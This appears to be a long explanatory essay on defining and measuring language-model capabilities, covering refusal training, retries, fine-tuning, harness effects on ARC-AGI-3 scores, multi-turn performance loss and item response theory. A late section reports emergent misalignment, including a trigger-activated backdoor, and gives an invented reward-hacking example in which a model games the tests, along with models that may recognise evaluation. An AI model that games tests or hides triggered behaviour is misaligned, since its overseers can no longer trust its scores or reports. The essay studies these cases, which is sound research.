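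A harder case is a model whose refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get it to try. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of this model, even though it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. Philosophers raised the same problem for the conditional analysis of human ability in the 1960s, using cases of people who would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. Recasting abilities as dispositions to succeed when trying does not obviously help, since Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that the dispositional approach inherits some of the conditional analysis's problems. Carnap's burnt match resembles the model in that nobody ever met the condition for testing it.

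Harding and Sharadin could adopt a fix from Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that the person have some practically available action that would typically lead to X if they tried it. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as the action. This gives a sensible answer about perfect refusal training. It also brings propensity back into the definition of capability, because a model that becomes less likely to try then gradually loses the ability.

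If a filter outside the model blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its generic ability to produce them, the ability it has across background conditions in general. It would lack the deployment-specific ability, the one it can exercise in the set-up that users interact with. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the generic ability to serve but can't use it where she is. Claude Opus 5 would be in the same position if Anthropic's block on searching compiled programs for flaws worked perfectly.

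### One success in a thousand

Suppose a model writes a working exploit for a security flaw in one of 1,000 runs. If it tried only in that run, it may have the ability but rarely use it, though a single success is weak evidence. If it tried in every run, it is unreliable under those conditions. Either way, the success is unlikely to be pure luck of UNIFORM's kind, because a working exploit is far too long to produce by choosing tokens at random.

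Philosophers also use the weaker sense of "can". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Alfred Mele distinguishes simple abilities from intentional ones. A person who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but no control over the result. Harding and Sharadin require something closer to control. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead uses a lower numerical threshold, close to zero, below which success is practically impossible, and an upper one above which the model counts as reliably able. The exploit writer falls between these two thresholds.

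Retries can change whether a model counts as having a capability. If a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. Somebody with a program that recognises a working exploit could build a harness that retries until the model finds one. Harding and Sharadin treat the sampling method as a background condition, so the harness seems to provide conditions in which the model reliably succeeds. But with enough retries and a program that checks proofs, even UNIFORM would eventually prove theorems. A claim that a model can do something therefore needs a limit on computation. Making 3,000 attempts takes little computation for some tasks, but making 10⁴⁷ attempts is infeasible for any task.

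The required reliability also depends on the stakes. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, people may worry if the model produces them in any situation. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would be a poor programming assistant, but at that rate it would produce about 1,000 working exploits in a million attempts.

### A model that succeeds only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so on their view it produces a new model, whose successes don't count as the old model's. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one starting from the old one's parameters.

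Fine-tuning can still provide evidence about the original model, because if success takes very little computation, the original probably had most of what the task requires. Fifty examples in the right format might teach a model to present answers it could already work out, but they would not teach it organic chemistry from nothing. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to draw out.

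Who has access to a model's parameters matters more here than whether a fine-tuned version counts as the same model. A developer that keeps the parameters private can control who fine-tunes the model. If it publishes them, anyone can train the model further, so "this model cannot do X" may be true of the published version but a poor guide to what people can do with it.

### A model that has memorised the answers

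Imagine a customer service model that can answer only 200 questions, whose correct answers it has memorised. Customers choose their question from a menu of the same 200. The model fails the ordinary perturbation test because it can't answer a slightly different question. But Harding and Sharadin say that when a claim concerns a particular deployment, testers should consider only changes that could occur there. Customers can't ask a new question in this deployment, so the model has the deployment-specific ability to answer their questions, even though it lacks the generic ability.

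*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) writes such claims as f|_A ≈ g, which means that model f behaves like function g over a set of inputs A. For the customer service model, A is the menu. If the company later adds a box where customers can type their own questions, A grows and the claim may become false, even though the model hasn't changed.

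In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP memorises a table of real observations and is right on 83% of a test. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², which leaves out air resistance, and is right on 76%. Someone who will only ask about times in the table should choose LOOK-UP. But LOOK-UP fails on any time that is not in the table, whereas EQUATION can still make a prediction.

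### Is "some set of conditions" too generous?

A model needs only one favourable set of background conditions to have an ability, which might seem to make abilities too easy to attribute. The requirement that the output be directed at X handles prompts that contain the answer, but it handles prompts that contain the method less easily. Suppose a model adds correctly only when the prompt includes full instructions for column addition. Its answers change with the numbers and stay the same when the tester rewords the question, so it passes the perturbation test. The model is adding, but much of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

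Harding and Sharadin can reply that this is an ability to add, and that a claim about deployment should treat as fixed whatever users cannot change. If users can supply the instructions, they will get correct sums. This reply seems right for users of a known product. It is less satisfying as a claim about the model alone, where "can add when given the method" would be more informative than "can add".

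### The same behaviour, differently explained

Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour does not always show what an output is directed at. If two capabilities would produce the same outputs under all conditions, no behavioural test can distinguish them. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of the test, which relies on changes that don't matter, can hardly be applied. It is also hard to say how much rewording a question needs before a memorised answer stops helping.

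Deliberately wrong answers are another problem for the protocol. Suppose a model computes every sum correctly and then adds one. It answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, however the tester phrases the questions. It passes both parts of the test for trying to add, but its answers are always wrong. A tester following the protocol would therefore conclude that it cannot add, although it must add to produce these answers. The fuller definition does better because "the sum plus one" explains the outputs better than "the sum" does, but the tester has to think of that explanation. An error of exactly one is easy to spot, but a model that varied its errors could be much harder to distinguish from one that is bad at arithmetic.

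Harding and Sharadin suggest that testers may have to look inside the model in such cases. *Foundational Challenges* describes a conception of capability based entirely on internals, in which a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, whether or not that circuit is ever active. This conception would correctly classify the model that adds one, but taken literally, it would also credit a model with an ability that no input could bring out. Chen and colleagues mention a similar worry about people, that someone whose brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplied it would not obviously understand it. Evidence from internals is most useful for choosing between explanations of what the model does, which is how Harding and Sharadin propose to use it.

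### Where the model ends

The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate to come next. Harding and Sharadin count only this function as the model. They treat the software that divides text into tokens, the method for choosing among the scores, the hidden instructions and the filters as background conditions. They admit this choice is largely a matter of convention. Their guiding idea is that whatever testers hold fixed in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model.

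The boundary therefore depends, awkwardly, on what testers have thought to vary. If everyone used the same bad prompt, that prompt would count as part of the model, and nobody could say that it was hiding the model's ability. The boundary would move as soon as someone tried a better prompt.

Chen and colleagues allow for several boundaries, distinguishing a trained system from an embedded system, which also has resources such as tools or the internet, and from a distributed system, which may include a person. They add that some products sold as a single system pass requests between several models, so outsiders may be unable to tell which model they are testing.

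Whether a harness counts as part of the system can be settled by convention, as long as people specify whether a claim is about the model alone or the model with its harness. By Harding and Sharadin's convention, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows before anyone built the Naptime harness, and Naptime elicited that ability. Someone who counts the harness as part of the system would say that Naptime created a more capable system. The two sides agree about every result, and can disagree only if both say "GPT-4" without mentioning the harness. Harding and Sharadin, however, think that very complex scaffolding makes a new model, though they don't say exactly when that happens.

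### Fair comparisons

If background conditions can hide an ability, giving two systems the same test may be unfair to one of them. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a remedy from research on infants and animals, which is to adapt the test to the subject's limitations. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so their clumsiness may have been hiding what they knew. Sometimes a difference remains even after the test is adapted. A chimpanzee's vocal tract can't produce English, so researchers taught one called Nim sign language instead, and he still failed to master its grammar.

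Firestone wants the same care in comparing people with machines, and gives examples from image recognition of three ways to take it:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to an image can make a machine mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several machines and altered images until they fooled the machines anyway. The altered cats had visibly doglike features, and people who saw them briefly also called them dogs.
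- Give people the machine's limits. Machines confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
- Give each its own version of the task. People recognise an object from a small piece of a picture until the piece shrinks past a certain point, and then they suddenly fail. Machines seemed to decline gradually, but on pieces selected for people. With pieces selected for machines, Funke and colleagues found the same sudden drop.

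Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people, and all nine did about as well as guessing. Firestone argues that none of the three kinds of unfairness explains this difference between the networks and people. The networks were of a type common at the time, so the result does not carry over to today's models, but it does show that fair testing can confirm a difference as well as remove one.

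A comparison can also be unfair in the other direction. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a model that invents references looks worse compared with an ideal scholar than with a tired student the night before a deadline.

Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions in which each does best, even if that means using a different prompt for each. Liang and colleagues instead gave every model the same prompts in HELM, a large project that compares language models, treating prompts as user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that this mixes up what a model can do with what its users can do.

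### What a user can do with it

Harding and Sharadin point out that "inexperienced programmers can write malware using the model" may be true even when "the model can write malware" is false. The model might produce only fragments and explain error messages while the programmer does the rest. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the ability then belongs to a distributed system of person and model, and neither needs to have it alone.

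A model may be able to find the flaw in a contract, but its user may never think to ask, or may ask in a way that produces only a bland summary. Users also differ in how well they can judge an answer. A model that writes a working exploit once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to a novice who cannot tell which exploits work, but an expert who can test them automatically can leave it running overnight to find a working one.

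## Why a model behaves differently in different settings

The same model, with the same parameters, may give one user a bland summary of a contract and alert another to the contract's hidden flaw. The difference comes from the text the model received, and perhaps from the software around it.

### A distribution for every context

A model's context is all the text it has to work from when it produces the next token: instructions, documents, the user's messages and its own earlier output. Given a context, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The harness picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

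> P(answer | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

A change anywhere in the context can change the probability of every token the model generates after it. Each generated token is then added to the context, so a bad start can make the output more likely to end badly.

Developers set these probabilities by adjusting the parameters, either to make example texts more probable or to make outputs that earned a reward more probable. Both methods directly shape the probabilities only in contexts that occur in training. In any other context the model still gives a distribution, but it depends on how the network generalises from training, which nobody chose and few people have checked.

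A small omission in training can greatly change a model's test score. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, trained an existing model on more text. Nearly all its scores improved, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, though the low score made this look like a loss of reasoning. The training program had ignored errors on the marker that ends a text, so nothing in this round of training taught the model when to stop. When Li and colleagues included those errors and left the data unchanged, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

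In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) write a model's expected score as p(x, c), where x is the task and c is the context, including the system prompt, the format of the request and the tools. A benchmark averages p over the tester's contexts, but users care about the average over their own. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a single average over both test-like contexts and ordinary use cannot reveal a difference between the two. Suppose one model always succeeds in test-like contexts and never in ordinary use, while another succeeds half the time in both. If testers mix the two kinds of context equally, both models have an expected score of 50%, and adding more runs would not distinguish them. A score therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and applying it to another setting requires a reason to think the difference does not matter.

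### Equal scores, different models

Because of the same gap in training, two models can perform alike on a test but differently elsewhere. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification. They trained sets of models on the same data by the same procedure, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models' scores were almost the same on ordinary test data but varied much more on harder tests, such as eye photographs taken with a type of camera that wasn't used for the training data. Many settings of the parameters fitted the training data about equally well, and the random numbers determined which one each run produced.

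Language models from different developers differ in far more than their random numbers. Li and colleagues note that two models with the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, may fail on entirely different kinds of problem. If two models each repair 400 of the 500 faults in the invented firm's benchmark, they may fail on the same 100 faults or on two sets of 100 with no faults in common. The firm cannot tell which from two scores of 80%, and the faults in its own code may be mostly of a kind that one of the models fails to repair.

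### Wording and format

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points on the institute's scale between requests phrased as questions and those phrased in other ways, so the result of a test with only one format would have depended heavily on which format it used.

For ordinary tasks, rewording often matters less. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) broke instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces of information, rephrased them and gave each model all the pieces at once as a list. Across 15 models, performance averaged 95.1% of its level with the original wording. Three small models kept only 86% to 92%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nothing on average. Some individual scores still changed a lot. Llama 3.3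 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, fell from 72.0% to 52.7% on programming tasks.

Wording can also affect the software around a model. Many products use retrieval, in which a search program finds documents and adds them to the context. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, gave such systems questions that require facts from several documents, then reworded the same questions as lists of clues. With BM25, a search method that matches words, the systems found 45.6% of the relevant passages for the original questions and 18.6% for the clue lists. The answer score fell by 11.7 points, from 36.5. With three search methods that first use a language model to pick out names or keywords, it fell by only 1.4 to 2.8 points. A test of the language model alone would not have shown this difference.

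### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. Its scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. In September 2026, the foundation behind it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. The two scores came from different harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

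The two headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model spends on thinking. The full results separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

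At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. An earlier experiment suggests why it is so large. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

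Reasoning effort affected Astra's scores much more in one harness than in the other. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 45 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort, while its scores in the Provider Adapter were all within 3.2 points of one another. More reasoning did not always improve the score or increase the cost. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, and the run with no reasoning cost about $50,000, compared with about $26,000 at maximum effort.

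Using more computation for repeated attempts helps only if the model already has a real chance of answering correctly. Before Li and colleagues gave their model extra training in mathematics, it solved none of the 2026 AIME problems, even with 128 attempts at each. After training on examples chosen to match its weaknesses, it solved 26.67% of the problems with the same number of attempts.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The higher score is better evidence of capability under Harding and Sharadin's definition, because one favourable set of conditions is enough to show it. It is also more relevant to users of ChatGPT and of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, because OpenAI keeps both features on in those products. A firm that connects the model to its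 own simple software may get results closer to the lower score.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage did so too. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the like-for-like comparison and still an enormous improvement over Sol.

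### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Benchmarks usually state a task completely in one message, but people often don't. To measure how much this hurts models' performance, Laban and colleagues split up 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, database queries and school mathematics. One original problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, the user, played by another language model, first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one message at a time.

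In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with the original single message. Every model did worse on every task. The result for the list version rules out rewording as the main cause. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues ran ten conversations and recorded two further quantities:

- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, so it describes a model's good runs.
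- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, so it describes how far apart the good and bad runs are.

Aptitude was 16% lower in conversations than with single messages, and unreliability was 112% higher. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. Reducing the randomness of their word choice did not solve the problem. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was still around 30 points in conversations, compared with 2.8 for single messages.

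Laban and colleagues found that models tend to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it. This is consistent with a model's output becoming part of its context, and one of their follow-up experiments supports it. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% with the list and 59.1% in conversation. When the user restated everything in a final message, the score rose only to 76.6%. That message contained all the information in the list, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts.

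Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They think models misread what the user wants, partly because the simulated user never objects to a wrong guess. Laban and colleagues had shuffled the pieces of information, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues put them in a sensible order and still saw OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fall from 92.7% to 48.5% on four tasks. The score recovered to 72.6% when another model rewrote each conversation as one complete request. A tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation had barely helped an older model, so forgetting is probably not the main cause.

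The rewriting does not settle the dispute, however, because it both clarifies the request and removes the wrong attempts. Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models cannot overcome the problem, since the information they need is missing from the context. It is missing early in a conversation, but by the last message the user has supplied all of it, and models do well when given the same information in a list.

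The loss in performance varies with the kind of conversation. In conversations that relied on retrieval, Handa and Azad found an average loss of 11.7% across ten models when the search program received all the user's messages so far. Some of that loss remained even when the program found every relevant passage. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) follows six models through eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost something that had worked earlier. DeepSeek-V3 started behind GPT-4o and finished ahead, so anyone choosing between them for a long job from first-round results would have chosen the wrong model. Input length alone can also reduce performance. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks.

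### System prompts and roles

A system prompt is text that whoever deploys a model puts before the user's messages. It often assigns the model a role, such as customer service agent for an airline, and sets rules for that role. The system prompt is part of the model's context, though developers usually train models to give it particular weight. Its details can affect the model's behavior, as they did in Opus 4.5's airline test.

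Test designers also choose what to leave out of a system prompt. Laban and colleagues did not warn the models that instructions would arrive in pieces. They expected a warning to change the models' behaviour, but thought real systems would rarely include one. Their 39% figure therefore applies to models without a warning. A firm whose customers always give instructions in pieces could add one, but would have to run its own test to find out how much it helped.

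### Training that changes more than its target

Fine-tuning a model on one task changes parameters that also produce its answers to everything else. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote such code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned version also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. It said that AI should enslave humanity when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and also found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

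The 20% applies to selected questions, so it is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see such answers. The difference from the original model is still striking. In a control experiment in the team's earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect disappeared. Training a model to produce flawed code is therefore not enough to cause the effect. It also seems to matter that the user has not asked for flaws. A referee describes the same control in the journal's *Peer Review File*.

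This looks like underspecification again. The training examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", so they do not determine which one the network will learn. When the code is for a class, the flaws have an innocent purpose, and "harm the user" no longer fits. This explanation is plausible but not established. Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that kind of behaviour in others, but how the behaviour spreads remains unclear.

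In another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions, but only when the prompt contained the trigger. Testers who did not know the trigger could have asked those questions without seeing anything wrong. Scores from before fine-tuning are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards, and new tests that cover only the target task would miss such a change.

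### Rewards that come from a scorer

When developers train with rewards, some procedure has to decide which outputs deserve them. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model learns to repair software and earns a reward whenever its repair passes the automated tests. It can repair the fault, which works 40% of the time, or write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results, which works 90% of the time. If q is the share of attempts in which it takes the shortcut, then:

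> Share of attempts rewarded = 0.9q + 0.4(1 − q)
>
> Share of faults really repaired = 0.4(1 − q)

At q = 0.1, the model earns a reward in 45% of attempts and repairs 36% of the faults. Training that maximises the reward pushes q towards 1, where the model earns a reward in 90% of attempts and repairs nothing. On a benchmark whose tests have the same weakness, this would look like steady progress.

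Real cases are harder to interpret because a model may both improve and learn what the scorer rewards. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the models recognising that they are being tested. Liu and colleagues suspect that rewards also contribute to the failures in conversation. Training favours helpful answers and often penalises evasive ones, so a model that lacks information has some incentive to guess where a person would ask. They argue for this explanation but do not test it by changing the rewards.

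### Do newer models vary less?

Many of these results would soon matter less if newer models varied less. There is some evidence that they vary less with rewording. In the 2025 experiment, stronger models handled the list better than weaker ones, although this compares models by strength more than by age.

Newer models lose only slightly less accuracy in conversations than older ones did. Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onwards, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The Decoder describes the new drop as a comparison with the list, not with the original instruction. If so, the matching figure for 2025 would be roughly 36%, and the drop would have shrunk by about 3 percentage points, not 6.

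*MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how well assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, is more encouraging about GPT-5, which was nearly stable as the state of the conversation changed. The open models degraded much more. Compaction, which had helped Sol so much at puzzle games, did not help every model in this test. One small open model recovered substantially after it, but Claude Haiku 4.5 got slightly worse.

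On medical questions, by contrast, the newer model's score fell more. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 dropped 16.2 points after the opening question, from 75.2 to 59.0, while the older GPT-4o dropped 8.0, from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, which could explain part of both drops but less easily explains why GPT-5's was about twice as large.

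Handa and Azad avoided that problem by asking every question both on its own and in conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna, the highest scorer of their ten models, lost an average of 5.4 points in conversation. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which ranked fifth on single questions, lost 0.7 points. But the gap between its good and bad runs widened, and its unreliability nearly doubled.

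## Estimating ability from scores

If the invented firm's model had faced a different 500 faults, collected in the same way, it would probably not have repaired exactly 400 of them. The standard error describes how much a score typically varies from one such sample to the next. For a success rate p on n items, it is:

> Standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

A score of 80% on 500 faults has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. A rival model that scored 83% on another 500 faults might be no better. The comparison would be more precise if both models attempted the same faults, because they often fail on the same ones.

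The formula assumes that the items are independent draws from the population the claim is about. If the firm cares about its own code, the benchmark's faults come from a different population, and the interval does not account for the difference.

### Items that come in clusters

Suppose the 500 faults come from 50 programs, with ten faults in each. A model that copes well with one program's design will probably repair most of its ten faults, so the tenth fault adds less information than the first. If items come in clusters of m and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With a ρ of 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.4 points and the interval widens to 6.7 points either way. The 500 faults then provide as much information as about 135 independent ones. If the model repaired either all or none of the faults in each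 program, they would provide only as much as 50, and the interval would be 11 points either way.

Repeated attempts at one question, or at several wordings of it, also form a cluster. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, handle this with a clustered bootstrap. A program draws questions at random, with replacement, keeping all the answers to each question together. It recalculates the average score and repeats the process many times to see how much the average varies. Drawing single answers instead would treat 20 answers to one question as 20 independent results and make the confidence interval too narrow. When testers can collect only a limited number of answers, Jo and Wilson recommend using a few wordings of each question, at least three, and as many questions as the limit allows.

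### From a success rate to an ability

Even an exact success rate is not yet an ability. Testers need a statistical model that connects the two, and Jo and Wilson argue that most of them use classical test theory without mentioning it:

> φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is random error. The theory assumes the errors average to zero and are unrelated to the true score. Averaging over the items then gives a good estimate of θ, and every item counts equally.

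Item response theory, which underlies many adaptive exams for people, lets items differ:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The item's discrimination, a, measures how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. On an item with a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time. The theory also assumes that, for a model of a given ability, success on one item does not make success on another more likely.

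In this invented example, all four items have a difficulty of 0, but two of them discriminate much better than the others:

| Item | Discrimination | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% |
| Estimated ability | | 0.86 | −0.86 |

The estimate is the value of θ that makes the model's answers most probable. Weak models get items 3 and 4 right almost as often as strong ones do, perhaps because their wording is unclear, so failing them lowers Model A's estimate only slightly. Four items are far too few in practice, because each of these estimates has a standard error of about 0.93.

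If all the items discriminated equally well, the two models would get the same estimate, even if one had solved only the hard items and the other only the easy ones. Difficulty matters when models take different tests. If every item has a discrimination of 1, a score of 80% on items of difficulty 1 implies an ability of about 2.4, while 80% on items of difficulty −1 implies about 0.4.

The difficulties usually come from other models' answers, so adding new systems to the pool can change the estimated ability of an old one that has not itself changed. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) point out this problem in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. They instead estimate one system's abilities from how its success varies with the measured demands of the tasks. They tried this on 68 programs that had competed to find rewards in a virtual arena. A program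 that misses distant rewards probably navigates badly, and one that misses small rewards probably sees badly. They multiplied the two chances of success because good navigation does not help a program that cannot see the reward. As in Burden's maze example, the method needs tasks with measurable demands.

Skill-mastery models replace the single ability with a list of skills that a model either has or lacks:

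> P(success) = 1 − s if the model has every skill the item needs
>
> P(success) = g if it lacks any of them

The slip probability s allows for careless errors and the guess probability g for lucky answers. Jo and Wilson's example is the sum 3 + 4 − 1, which needs both addition and subtraction. With s = 0.05 and g = 0.25, a model that cannot subtract would still get a quarter of such items right. Another version of the statistical model requires only one of the listed skills, which suits items that can be solved in several ways.

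The results depend on which skills someone decides each item needs. Jo and Wilson analysed the same set of answers with two skill structures. In the simpler structure, poor social reasoning was the only possible cause of poor film recommendations. The other structure added poor world knowledge as a possible cause, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

### Errors that do not average out

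All these methods treat whatever ability does not explain as random error. Jo and Wilson argue that this is roughly reasonable for people but wrong for AI systems, whose errors shift systematically with the circumstances of the test. They rewrite the score on item i as:

> φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The three new terms are the shifts described in the previous section, caused by the wording of the item (x), by settings such as the randomness of word choice (h), and by context such as the system prompt (c). A benchmark usually has one wording for each question, and the same few people or the same procedure often produced all of them, so the shifts may tend to go in the same direction. If a benchmark's style of wording raises a model's score by five points, testing the model on 5,000 items instead of 500 narrows the interval but doesn't remove the five-point error.

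In classical test theory, the true score can be defined as the average score under the conditions of the test, including the wording. Under that definition there is no bias, but the estimate applies only to those conditions, and people usually don't report it that way.

To see how much wording matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks. Four tasks came from LMEntry, which has simple questions such as which of two words has more letters. The other four came from BBH and included detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The researchers gave each model 20 wordings of each question and also changed the order of the answer options.

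Scores on the original wording differed from the average over the new wordings by up to 15 points in either direction. On a rhyming task, Llama 3B scored below its average on the original wording, while Qwen 7B and Gemma 4B scored above theirs, so no single correction for wording could fix all the scores. Averaging over the wordings also changed some rankings. On the causal questions, Gemma 1B scored higher than Gemma 4B on the original wording, and a smaller Qwen model scored higher than Qwen 7B, but averaging reversed both results.

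The models are tiny by current standards. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were about 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA. The stronger models that Laban and colleagues tested were also less affected by rewording. Jo and Wilson held the settings and the context fixed, so their experiment is evidence for only one of the three shifts. Evidence for the other two comes from elsewhere, such as the 35.9-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores in its two harnesses.

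Averaging over wordings also assumes that the shifts cancel out across all the ways people would naturally ask the question. Nobody knows the distribution of those natural wordings. Rewordings from one language model may share a style, in which case averaging only replaces one style with another.

### Ability or size?

Testers can also analyse many benchmarks at once using factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that explain why some scores rise and fall together. If two mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical ability, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on history questions.

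Ability is hard to estimate from language models' scores because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspects that earlier studies mistook model size for ability. In one of them, by Ilić and Gignac, a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores among 591 models. In another, by Burnell and colleagues, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

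Kearns's structured capabilities model lets size influence the factors directly and replaces the straight line between factors and scores with an S-shaped curve, which starts at the score for random guessing and flattens out near 100%. Kearns fitted it to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 BBH tasks. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, while in the structured model the two largest accounted for 41% and 36%.

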